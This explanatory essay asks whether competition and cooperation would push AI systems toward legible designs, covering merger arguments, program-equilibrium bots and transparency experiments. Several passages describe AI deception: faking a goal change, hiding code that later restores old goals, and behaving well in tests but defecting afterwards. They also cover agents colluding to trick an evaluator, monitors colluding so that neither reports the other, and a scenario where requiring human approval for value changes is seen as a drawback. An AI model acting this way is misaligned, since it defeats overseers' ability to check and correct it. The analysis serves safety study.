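# Would the Gains from Cooperation Push Advanced AI Systems toward Legible, Verifiable Designs?

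## The argument that AI systems would redesign themselves to be read

An AI system is legible to a given reader if that reader can work out from the system's internals what it will do and why. Few advanced AI systems today are legible to anybody. Most are large neural networks made up of billions of numbers set by training. Anyone with a copy can inspect every number, but nobody can tell from them what the network would pursue across all situations, so such systems are opaque. The question is whether opacity would last among AI systems that have different goals and roughly equal abilities, and that deal mostly with one another. A system that can prove its goals to a stranger can make deals that an opaque system cannot. Some writers infer that advanced systems would redesign themselves to be legible, or would lose out to systems that are. The idea grew out of a 2008 mailing-list message and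 took its present form in a 2019 discussion.

Legibility requires more than verifiability. A claim about a system is verifiable if a party that does not trust the system can check it, but many verifiable claims have nothing to do with the system's goals. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes AI agents that posted cryptographic keys and signed their messages because they could coordinate more easily once they could tell peers from impersonators. A signature ties a message to whoever holds the key, but it doesn't reveal the key-holder's goals.

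### Trading and merging

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, posted the 2008 message, *trade or merge?*, to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Dai (2008) started with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they have to pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of those costs but brings agency costs, the ongoing expense of getting managers and staff to act for the owners.

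Dai suggested that two AI systems could avoid most of the costs of supervising staff and enforcing contracts by building a joint successor that pursues an agreed compromise between their goals, and handing it all their information and assets. Each original system would have to check only once, during construction, that the successor will really pursue that compromise. Trading partners, by contrast, have to monitor each other for as long as they trade.

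Dai stated the compromise in terms of utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent that has one picks the action with the highest expected number. If system A's function U_A counts paperclips and system B's function U_B counts thumbtacks, the successor maximises

w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

where w, somewhere between 0 and 1, is A's weight and the thing A and B haggle over.

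The benefit is easiest to see in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect and neither can bind itself beforehand. With A's payoff first, the outcomes are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A gets 1 more by defecting whatever B does (3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if B defects). The same is true for B, so both defect and get 0, though both would prefer the 2 they would get by cooperating. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that classical game theory recommends this outcome as well as predicting it, because a rational player never chooses an action that does worse whatever the other side does.

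A joint successor that controls both moves has no such problem. With equal weights, it values mutual cooperation at 2, one-sided defection at 1 and mutual defection at 0. It picks mutual cooperation whenever w, the weight on A's payoff, is between 1/4 and 3/4. Above 3/4, it would have A defect while B cooperates, and B would refuse to merge because it can get 0 by staying out.

Dai later gave an example with higher stakes. Suppose it is common knowledge that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could instead settle the outcome by rolling a ten-sided die with the same odds, and keep the money. But if nothing binds A to the result, A goes to war whenever it loses the roll, and B's chance of being conquered rises from 0.9 to 0.99. B is then better off not rolling. The two countries can save the money only if B can tell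 in advance that A would accept a losing roll.

Dai concluded from the one-check advantage that a society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a single one. Minds that can't merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue the common utility function, with a trusted third party verifying the change. This process might stop when only two are left, because there would be no third party to verify the change.

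One remark in the message weakens the argument that others later built on it. Dai thought that checking a new machine during its construction would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. If that is right, the two parent AIs can stay opaque, because only their successor has to be legible, and only to them.

The parents' own internals matter again when they bargain over w. Dai granted in 2019 that AIs would probably need to look inside each other's networks to settle the weights. A party whose goals nobody can check has an incentive to misstate them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) gives a small-scale example in which a trader who would give ten oranges for one apple pretends to want apples less in order to give only five.

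The weighted sum works when the parties hold the same beliefs, but *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that when their beliefs differ, a successor with fixed weights can leave both worse off, each by its own reckoning, than another policy would. To avoid this, a policy has to judge each party's goal by that party's own beliefs and, over time, shift weight toward the party whose beliefs better predicted what the successor observed. For example, if the weights start equal, and A gave a probability of 0.8 to what the successor then sees while B gave 0.2, the weights move to 0.8 and 0.2. In effect, the parties bet their shares in the successor on their forecasts, and each expects to win. Critch's derivation assumes that both parties know the successor's policy and each other's beliefs, so beliefs have to be legible as well as goals, which is more than Dai's message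 suggests.

### The exchange of 2019

Eleven years later, Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that such laws would continue to protect humans too. Dai also argued that any safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs, and doubted that methods that let humans shut a system down would do so.

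The argument about legibility arose in the comments, where one reader objected that even an AI that behaves as if it maximised a utility function may encode that function in a neural network, in a form that is hard to write down. Dai answered that it would be enough to isolate the part of each network that encodes the goal and optimise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs, without writing either function down.

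But an AI's goal may be so entangled with the rest of the system that no separate part contains it, and the entanglement may get worse as the system gets smarter. In that case, Dai wrote, it was not clear why there wouldn't be other AIs, "nearly as intelligent", with cleanly separable utility functions. Because only those AIs could merge, they would outcompete the entangled ones.

Spelled out, the argument runs:

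1. AI systems with different goals can gain a lot by cooperating.
2. Part of the gain comes only from deals in which each side can check what the other side, or their joint successor, will pursue.
3. Legible systems can supply that proof and opaque systems cannot.
4. Legible systems nearly as capable as the best opaque ones are possible, and some process will find them.
5. So legible systems accumulate more resources, and opaque systems either redesign themselves or become rare.

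The argument depends most on step 4, which Dai argued for least. Hanson found the general claim that AIs would be vastly better at coordination "implausible on its face", and had noted elsewhere that even parties with identical values can coordinate badly. Dai replied that AI designers, or evolution among AIs, will search a much larger space of possible minds than biology did. Dai argued that some of those minds must coordinate far better than humans do, and that the search will favour them because coordination is a competitive advantage.

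That is a decent reason to think good coordinators are possible, but it doesn't show that they are nearly as capable as the alternatives. Dai conceded that the search might have to give up coordination for something else, but saw no specific reason to expect this.

Leskelä (2020), in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, noted that progress in AI was coming mostly from training ever larger systems in ever more complex environments, and much less from understanding how general intelligence works. If that route leads to the most capable systems, they will be messy and hard to read in roughly the way brains are. People who first discussed AIs inspecting each other's code had assumed much tidier systems.

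### Why a system would change itself

A system will redesign itself only if the redesign looks worthwhile by its current goals. This holds even when the redesign would change those goals, so a paperclip maximiser considering a switch to thumbtacks will judge the switch by the number of paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) sets out when it would switch. The AI must expect the change to lead to a better outcome by its old utility function. It will usually expect that only if it cares how other agents treat it and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

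An AI may have to change its goal, rather than keep the old one and act as the new one would recommend, because other agents respond to the goal itself. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a scanner that reads utility functions, who will shoot an agent unless its utility function changes. Changing only its behavior would not help. In a milder case, an AI promises a reward that it will have no reason to deliver once it has got what it wanted. If the AI visibly gives itself a strong distaste for breaking its word, the other party can believe the promise, and the AI comes out ahead by its original standard.

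The same logic applies to legibility. The paper opens with a story in which an AI's programmers start to worry that it is only pretending to care about people. The AI rewrites the code that determines its utility function so that humans can understand it more easily, but keeps the plain-language description of the goal the same. Miller and colleagues also suggest that many AIs might converge on kinds of utility function that others can easily verify from the code. This is a stronger claim than Dai's, because the need for proof would shape what the systems want as well as how they store it.

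Leskelä's account of redesign is based on bargaining and centers on commitment ability, which is how well an agent can get others to hold the same model of its future behavior that it holds itself. Greater commitment ability might be enough to motivate AIs to move toward compact, readable designs, if they expect this to bring more gains from trade. Early systems that commit poorly would then be replaced by successors that commit well. Leskelä is cautious about all of this, noting that an elegant design need not be readable, because a simple principle can have many implementations. Methods that make a model interpretable by construction also tend to limit what else it can do.

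Research on interpretable models offers a counterargument to that last point. Many different models often do about equally well on a given prediction task, and a large set of good models is likely to include some that people can understand. If this held for general intelligence, step 4 would hold too. Leskelä thinks it may extend quite poorly, especially where computing power is scarce and competition is stiff, which are the conditions where it must hold for the argument to work.

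### Objections

Paulson's *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) disputes step 3, comparing the idea that AIs will cooperate by reading each other's source code to the idea that humans might cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans. He also doesn't think an AI could easily copy its counterpart and run it in a sealed environment to see what it does, because AIs will find that hard for the same reasons humans do.

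The comparison somewhat understates how accessible a network is, since a brain scan is blurry while a copy of a network is exact and can be run. But it is a good comparison for how hard the two are to understand. Biologists have the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, all 302 neurons, yet Leskelä notes that after years of trying to emulate the worm, they still could not explain most of what it does.

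One of Dai's two replies to Paulson was that an AI that keeps improving itself will likely end up representing its values explicitly, because doing so protects against drift and manipulation and also makes coordination easier. This strengthens the argument, since protection against drift and manipulation gives a system reason to make its values explicit even if deals with others are worth little. But while a wary partner may find it easy to read a file that lists the system's goals, it is harder to establish that the rest of the system acts on that file.

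Dai's other reply was that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. A commenter proposed doing this with two opaque networks by letting each one score every situation and adding the scores. This would produce a combined system, but each parent would have to accept a component it can't read, which might score ordinary situations honestly and a few decisive ones very differently, so the trust problem would remain inside the successor. Dai added that AIs with simpler values, such as a paperclip maximiser, would have the advantage under both approaches, which he called bad news for AI risk.

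Free riding is a different worry. One participant in the 2019 discussion pointed out that cooperation does not automatically win in evolution, because selection favours organisms that take the benefits of cooperation without contributing, where they can. Dai replied that he meant only cooperation with some mechanism that ensures it is mutual.

That answers the objection as long as the mechanism is hard to fake, but Miller and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it would be. An AI does best if others falsely believe it has changed its goals, so it has a strong incentive to fake the change. It might also really adopt the new goal but hide a virus near its code that restores the old one later. Leskelä describes a version that no inspection of the AI would catch, in which the system changes something in its surroundings that will matter later, before it makes itself readable. Partners who know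 about these tricks will spend resources looking for them and will put less trust in what they see.

Honest systems also have a reason to avoid being read. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong goes away, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who can't tell raids the fields. If the defender can't lie, its silence reveals that the castle is weak, because it would have said so if the castle were strong. If the defender loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 3 when the fields are raided, a defender that can't lie loses 5 on average. One that everybody knows can lie loses 3, because the attacker can't tell whether the castle is strong and always raids the fields.

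A fully legible system is like the defender that cannot lie. The paper suggests limiting the damage by having AIs submit their code to a program that reports only their utility functions. But the program has to be able to find the utility function in the code, so the proposal already assumes much of the legibility in question.

### What does the selecting

Dai mentioned "AI designers or evolution" together, and the comments moved freely between AIs that rebuild themselves and AIs that lose out to rivals. These selection pressures are different and depend on different assumptions.

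To redesign itself, a system has to predict deals it can't yet make and understand its own workings well enough to rewrite them without damaging what it cares about. An opaque system may understand itself little better than its partners do. It could build a more legible successor instead, but then it would have to make sure the new system has the right goal, which is the same problem its partners faced.

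When developers choose the designs, the pressure can start well before AIs are able to redesign anything, and it requires no foresight from the AIs. But developers respond to what customers will pay for and what regulators insist on, and it is hard to see why a company would pay to make its system better at merging with a competitor's when the gain from a merger goes to the AIs' goals. Developers are therefore more likely to produce systems that people can check in the respects people care about, and those checks may be of little use to another AI.

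Competition can select for legible designs without foresight or good intentions, provided that such designs already exist, there are many competitors, and the weaker ones disappear. Miller and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which many AIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and the AIs do not coordinate to soften the competition. Each day an AI meets a random partner in a game resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it earns more when a larger fraction, p, of its utility function serves to influence other agents. Under those conditions p approaches one, which means the surviving systems have given up nearly all of their original goals.

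The argument has to rule out coordination, which is odd because the supposed reward for changing is better cooperation. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that, to the extent that similar utility functions made the AIs better at cooperating, competition would ease and convergence would become less likely. They also note that an AI far more powerful than everything around it need not care how others treat it. So the pressure is absent if one system gets far ahead early, and it would presumably end if Dai's mergers left a single successor, since there would be no other system to convince.

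### When redesign would pay

A rough inequality helps to keep the quantities apart. It is an illustration, and no data stand behind the numbers. Let V be what a system would gain, as a share of its resources, from deals that need proof of what a party will pursue. Let q be the chance that the other side is able to check the proof, and a the share of V that the system could secure by some substitute, without anyone reading its internals. Let c be the cost of legibility, in capability, compute or speed. Redesign pays if

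q × V × (1 − a) > c

Suppose V = 10% and c = 5%. If the other side can check only half the time (q = 0.5) and substitutes already secure 60% of the value (a = 0.6), legibility brings in 2%, which is less than c, so the system should stay opaque. If checking always works (q = 1) and substitutes secure only 20% (a = 0.2), legibility brings in 8%, and the system should redesign itself.

Better tools for reading AI systems would not close that gap. If a is 0.6, even perfect checking raises the gain to only 4%, which is still less than the cost. Strategic losses like those in the castle case reduce V, as does whatever partners spend looking for hidden tricks.

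Much therefore depends on a, which the 2019 discussion hardly touched. Leskelä lists several possible substitutes, including chains of trust between systems that share components or a history, and an arbitrator with far more computing power that vets everyone's commitments. Experiments with language-model agents have begun to test others, including two that don't require anyone to read a neural network. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* assumes that promises by such agents are cheap talk, since an owner can start and stop agents at will and they may never build a stable reputation, so it gives them contracts instead. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), agents attach structured reasons to their proposals and face occasional audits, which rescued acceptable borderline proposals that a cautious checker would otherwise have rejected.

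Some cooperation may need no safeguards. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* cites 2026 reports of AI agents working together to trick an evaluator, and even ending their own runs to get information for others, which looked irrational for each agent individually. Those agents shared a goal, so the reports are weak evidence about how rivals would behave. Still, they suggest that the Prisoner's Dilemma may overstate how much proof AI systems would require from each other in practice.

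The inequality also leaves out other systems' choices. Many deals need proof from both sides, so the gain is proportional to the share of potential partners that are also legible. In the favourable case above, the gain becomes 8% times that share, which exceeds the 5% loss from redesign only if more than five eighths of the partners are already legible. Below that share, a system loses by making itself legible, so a population of opaque systems stays opaque. Two systems could avoid this problem by redesigning together, for example by building Dai's joint successor, because neither would have to become legible on its own and wait for the other.

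## Programs that read each other before they act

The clearest example of a gain from legibility comes from game theory, where researchers have studied computer programs that read each other's code before they play. The code is fully visible, and most of the programs are only a few lines long. This setup leaves out the main difficulty with neural networks, which is reading them, but it lets researchers work out exactly when being readable benefits a program.

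*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes the basic setting. Two people face a Prisoner's Dilemma, such as whether to open their disk space to public use, and each submits a program to choose for them. A computer runs both programs, and each program can read the other as a file and compare it with its own text before acting. A program equilibrium is a set of such programs in which no player can gain by replacing only their own.

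Two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium. Two programs that always cooperate are not, because either player could switch to one that always defects and get 3 instead of 2. But both players will cooperate in equilibrium if they submit the following program, which later writers call CliqueBot:

> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else, even a version with one extra space, gets at most 0 because the other player's CliqueBot defects. Unlike in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches to defecting also changes what the other side does.

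Tennenholtz also proved more generally that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome the players could reach by choosing or randomising their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. The programs play their agreed parts if all the texts match, and they punish any player whose text differs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself only 0, so very unequal outcomes also qualify. For example, B could always cooperate while A cooperates only 40% of the time. A would then average 2.6 and B 0.2, yet B could not do better by submitting a different program. Readable programs therefore make agreements possible without determining how the gains are divided.

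Conditional promises like these are common outside computing. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of legal contracts, where each party's commitment depends on the other's. Price matching is another. If every seller in a market promises to match competitors' prices, the monopoly price becomes each seller's best choice whatever the others do, and the sellers' cooperation leaves their customers paying more.

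### Why exact copies are not enough

CliqueBot is brittle. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if their programmers used different schemes for encoding programs as numbers, even though both follow the same rule. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would then have to work out in advance which programs to trust.

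CliqueBot also doesn't require legible code. It checks whether two files match without analyzing what either one does, so two copies of the same opaque neural network could pass the test as easily as two copies of a five-line program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) counts it as an example of cooperation based on similarity. Legibility starts to matter when programs can cooperate with others whose code differs from their own, by working out what that code will do.

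### Defect unless proof of cooperation

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot reads its opponent's code and searches for a mathematical proof, at most k characters long, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

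DupocBot handles simple opponents easily. If the opponent always defects, the statement "the opponent will cooperate" is false. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so the search fails and DupocBot defects. If the opponent always cooperates, there is a short proof of this, and if k is large enough, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. A k of ten characters would be too small for a proof about even the simplest program, but Critch and colleagues think a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be plenty.

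The outcome is much less obvious when DupocBot plays against another DupocBot. Each will cooperate only if it first finds a proof that the other will cooperate. It seems that such a proof would have to show that one program proves that the other proves that the first proves, and so on forever. No proof of limited length could do that, so both searches should fail and both programs should defect. When Critch and colleagues put the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% of them expected both programs to defect.

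The two programs do cooperate, because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove the conditional "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. There is usually no way to prove the conditional for a statement that nobody has proved, but for the statement that two DupocBots cooperate, it follows from their code. Barasz and colleagues set out the argument for FairBot, an earlier version with no limit on the length of its search. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.

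1. If B has a proof, then A is true, because the first program will find the proof and cooperate. In the same way, if A has a proof, then B is true.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. Any proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. So if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

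Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. In Critch and colleagues' explanation, the sentence is roughly "If this sentence has a proof, then both programs will cooperate." Suppose it had a proof. The programs could check that proof and combine it with the sentence to prove that they will cooperate, which would make them cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate. That conclusion is the sentence itself, so this reasoning proves the sentence. The sentence therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

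DupocBot's proof must also fit within k characters, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that it does once k is large enough. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different proof systems.

DupocBot also can't be exploited. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and because the proof system is sound, the opponent does cooperate. So DupocBot never gets −1, and its opponent never gets 3. The most a player can get against DupocBot is 2, and submitting another DupocBot achieves that, so a pair of DupocBots is a program equilibrium.

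DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, within k characters, that the other program will cooperate. If a program would cooperate but its code is too tangled for DupocBot to prove this within the limit, DupocBot defects and the program gets −1. It would have gotten 0 by defecting. This is a small model of the argument that legible systems have access to deals that opaque ones do not.

### Readable code that surprises its readers

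Critch and colleagues also examine CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. It therefore never exploits anybody, but two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large. The argument is the same as before with the actions swapped. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

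CupodBot does badly against DupocBot too. Critch and colleagues suspected this but could not prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Colomban Duclaux and colleagues, proved it in November 2026 for a specific proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns DupocBot into CupodBot and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

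Specialists have also mispredicted how such programs behave. Critch and colleagues designed a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. They gave its behavior against an unconditional cooperator as an easy exercise, with the answer that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large k, the program defects against every opponent. If it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, you defect", it defects, which makes the statement true because its first half is false. Since finding a proof of the statement would make it true, Löb's theorem implies that a proof exists whatever the opponent does.

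The designers had the complete code of a program a few lines long and still got its behavior wrong. So open code alone does not make a program legible, even a short one.

Cooperation can also be hard to prove when it depends on a proof search failing. A program called EBot first checks whether its opponent would cooperate with an unconditional defector, and defects if so. DupocBot would not cooperate with the defector, because it would find no proof that the defector cooperates, so EBot goes on to cooperate with DupocBot. But to prove that EBot will cooperate, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters that its own search for proofs of up to k characters would fail against the defector.

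A proof that a search fails can be longer than the search allows. Suppose a program searches for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof system would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. If a search's failure could always be proved within the search's own length limit, that limit would also allow a proof that this program defects, and the search would have found it.

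How much longer these proofs have to be is an open problem in logic. Barasz and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with PrudentBot, a program that takes advantage of unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot. They let it use a stronger proof system to prove that certain searches fail. A program with a limited search can't do this and needs a higher limit. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that the proofs don't fit within the limit, then repeat the analysis assuming they do.

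Searching for proofs can also take too long. Critch and colleagues' version of DupocBot tries every string of characters in order, which takes exponentially more time as the proof gets longer. They suggest trying likely proofs first. If the known proof of mutual cooperation came first on the list, two DupocBots would finish in a fraction of a second, though this requires some agreement on how to write them. Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do instead of running the searches, which would be impractical. They used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

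### Which programs survive

Duclaux and colleagues then used these results to study which programs players would choose from a library of eight, with the same payoffs as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. The last column assumes that proofs of a failed search don't fit within the limit.

| Program | Rule | Against DupocBot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | Both cooperate |
| DefectBot | Always defects | Both defect |
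| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent would do to CooperateBot | Both cooperate |
| DBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, otherwise cooperates | DBot cooperates, DupocBot defects |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | Both defect |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it | EBot cooperates, DupocBot defects |
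| DupocBot | Defects unless it can prove that the opponent cooperates | Both cooperate |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects | CupodBot cooperates, DupocBot defects |

Players may also randomise among programs. The analysis gives 21 basic equilibria, from which all the others can be built by mixing. In 16, both players always cooperate and each gets 2. In one, each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth. Both then cooperate with probability 11/18, and each gets 1.5 on average. In the remaining four, which use only DefectBot and OBot, both always defect and each gets 0.

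DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and in each one every player submits it with probability at least 1/9. Being able to read each other's code makes cooperation possible, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if everybody else submits DefectBot, no single player can gain by submitting something else.

To see which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics, in which a program becomes more common whenever it earns more than the population's average. They started 1,000 populations with random mixes of the eight programs, and all 1,000 reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run, making up about 15% to 100% of the final population. In 955 runs, it survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

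The result holds up fairly well under other assumptions. Adding two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with everybody except DupocBot, reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. The share was 95.9% with the original eight programs and the assumption that proofs of a failed search do fit within the limit.

These simulations are the closest thing so far to a demonstration that competition favors legible cooperators. However, they start with DupocBots already making up an eighth of the population on average, and they include no penalty for writing readable code or for reading anyone else's. Even a small penalty would matter. As an illustration, suppose that each encounter lowers a DupocBot's payoff by 0.1 and that everyone else is a DefectBot. If DupocBots make up a share x of the population, their average payoff is 2x − 0.1, while the DefectBots' is 0. DupocBots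 therefore spread only if they already make up more than 5% of the population.

If checking other programs lowered a program's payoff, DupocBot would also be at a disadvantage after it had taken over the population. In a fully cooperative population, CooperateBot gets the same 2 without checking anybody, so it would keep the full payoff and gradually replace DupocBot. The population would then be vulnerable to DefectBot again.

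### When programs know only part of the code

Real systems rarely see each other's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with partial transparency, where each program receives only a set of probabilities for which of the eight programs it is facing. The experiment has two settings:

- **Transparency** is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. With eight equally likely programs there are 3 bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.5 means that 1.5 bits remain on average.
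- **Caution** is how much of the probability has to fall on programs that a program would cooperate with before it cooperates. At a caution of 0.8, for example, DupocBot cooperates if it is at least 80% likely to be facing a program that it can prove would cooperate.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. This was with information about behavior, which makes programs hard to tell apart if they act alike. The researchers also tried information about code, which makes programs hard to tell apart if their text is alike. The lowest transparency that allowed full cooperation was:

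| Caution | Information about behavior | Information about code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Programs that require certainty need full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency. In those ranges, populations kept cycling, and both sides cooperated about a fifth of the time.

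If real AI systems behaved like this, small steps toward legibility might bring no benefit until a system had taken enough of them. This is an inference that the experiment does not test. At a caution of 0.8, raising transparency from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves every population defecting. If each step also has some drawback, a process that keeps only immediately beneficial changes would never reach 0.48. A developer or an AI that plans ahead could still make the whole change at once.

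This result depends on two assumptions that may not hold. First, there is a single threshold only if proofs of a failed search don't fit within the limit. If they do fit, full cooperation is also possible at the higher levels of caution in some separate ranges of low transparency. Second, the programs in a population are all assumed to be equally cautious. In a market where some partners are much less cautious than others, a system that became slightly more legible might win over the least cautious first, and the reward would then grow more gradually.

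The experiment also leaves transparency to a designer, who decides how much both sides can learn. No program chooses to reveal itself or gives anything up to do so. The experiment shows that mutual transparency brings a reward, but not that a system acting alone would seek that reward. Critch and colleagues note that an earlier framework by Kalai and others does let designers choose whether to make their programs readable. Duclaux and colleagues take the designer's point of view because they worry about collusion between AI agents meant to check each other. Mutual cooperation between such agents could mean that neither reports the other, so the designer may want to keep transparency below the threshold.

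What the information reveals also matters. Suppose each player could swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the player likes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, when players don't randomise, the possible outcomes are then the same as in the original game, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. DupocBot also loses its guarantee against exploitation, because an opponent that looks like a cooperator may defect. Testing a system from the outside has the same problem if the system can tell a test from a real interaction, because it can behave well in the test and defect afterwards.

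### Running a program without understanding it

Programs can also cooperate by running each other's code, without proving anything about it. If each program always simulates the other and copies what it does, they never finish, because each simulation starts another one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a simple fix, in which each program cooperates without running a simulation with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations stops after 20 programs on average. The last one cooperates, and each of the others copies it.

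Simulating the other program works even when that program is "not very interpretable", so it seriously challenges the claim that only legible systems can provide the proof that deals require. An opaque network can take part as long as its partner has an exact copy to run. The simulating program does take a small risk, since it will cooperate with a defector 5% of the time. The method is also harder to use with more players. If each of three programs simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process may never end.

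The copy must also match the system that will actually act, and it must not be able to tell that it is being simulated. Paulson's doubts about whether AIs could run their counterparts in a sealed environment apply here. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, wrote that nobody had yet studied such simulations among strategic agents in the real world, and that mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications. An opaque system might avoid both problems by having a small, readable program act for it. A language model could write such a program itself.

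### Threats and incompatible demands

An agent that can prove it will keep a promise can usually also prove it will carry out a threat. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which works better if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. They also point out that some threats are credible only if no human can step in, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to a machine. The Soviet Union, for instance, built its Perimeter system to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated.

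A system that makes threats has an extra reason to be redesigned to be legible, because a threat works better if the target can verify it. So the pressure toward legibility could be strong even where cooperation offers little. But a likely target has a reason to stay opaque if reading it would reveal that it gives in to threats.

Commitments can also do damage when both sides would prefer a deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done. An AI could promise to back down if the demands were incompatible, but a rival that could read this promise would have a reason to demand more.

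Tennenholtz's general result has the same gap. If A submits the program for the split that gives A 2.6, and B submits the program for the split that gives B 2.6, the two texts don't match, so each program punishes the other player and both players get 0.

In response, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Suppose A and B are negotiating over a successor's values. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. They could both keep their demands but agree that if the talks fail, each will attempt a takeover without using doomsday devices. Neither side has to accept the other's idea of a fair split, and a failed negotiation does less damage.

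Another version is a surrogate goal. An agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about something new and harmless than about the agent's original goal. The successor gives in to threats exactly as often as the agent would have, so others lose nothing by threatening the new thing instead. If they carry out the threat, the original goal is unharmed.

The difficulty is getting each side to agree. An agent may worry that others will demand more once they know conflict will do less damage, or the two sides may insist on different improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk points to results from 2024 that give conditions under which each agent would prefer to take part. But these results assume that agents can check precisely how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments, which requires more legibility than a simple promise. Whether surrogate goals could work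 with less legibility is an open question.

The center expects that advanced AIs will probably use such methods by default. It worries that early decisions, even ones that look sensible, could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve the change.

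## Language models that let readable code act for them

People wrote the programs in the last section to be readable. A large neural network is not readable, but it can write a program that is. The network could use a small program of this kind as a readable delegate, which acts for it in one deal and which others can check. If its partners only need to know what the delegate will do, the network itself may not have to become legible. That would weaken the claim that only legible systems can supply the proof that some deals require.

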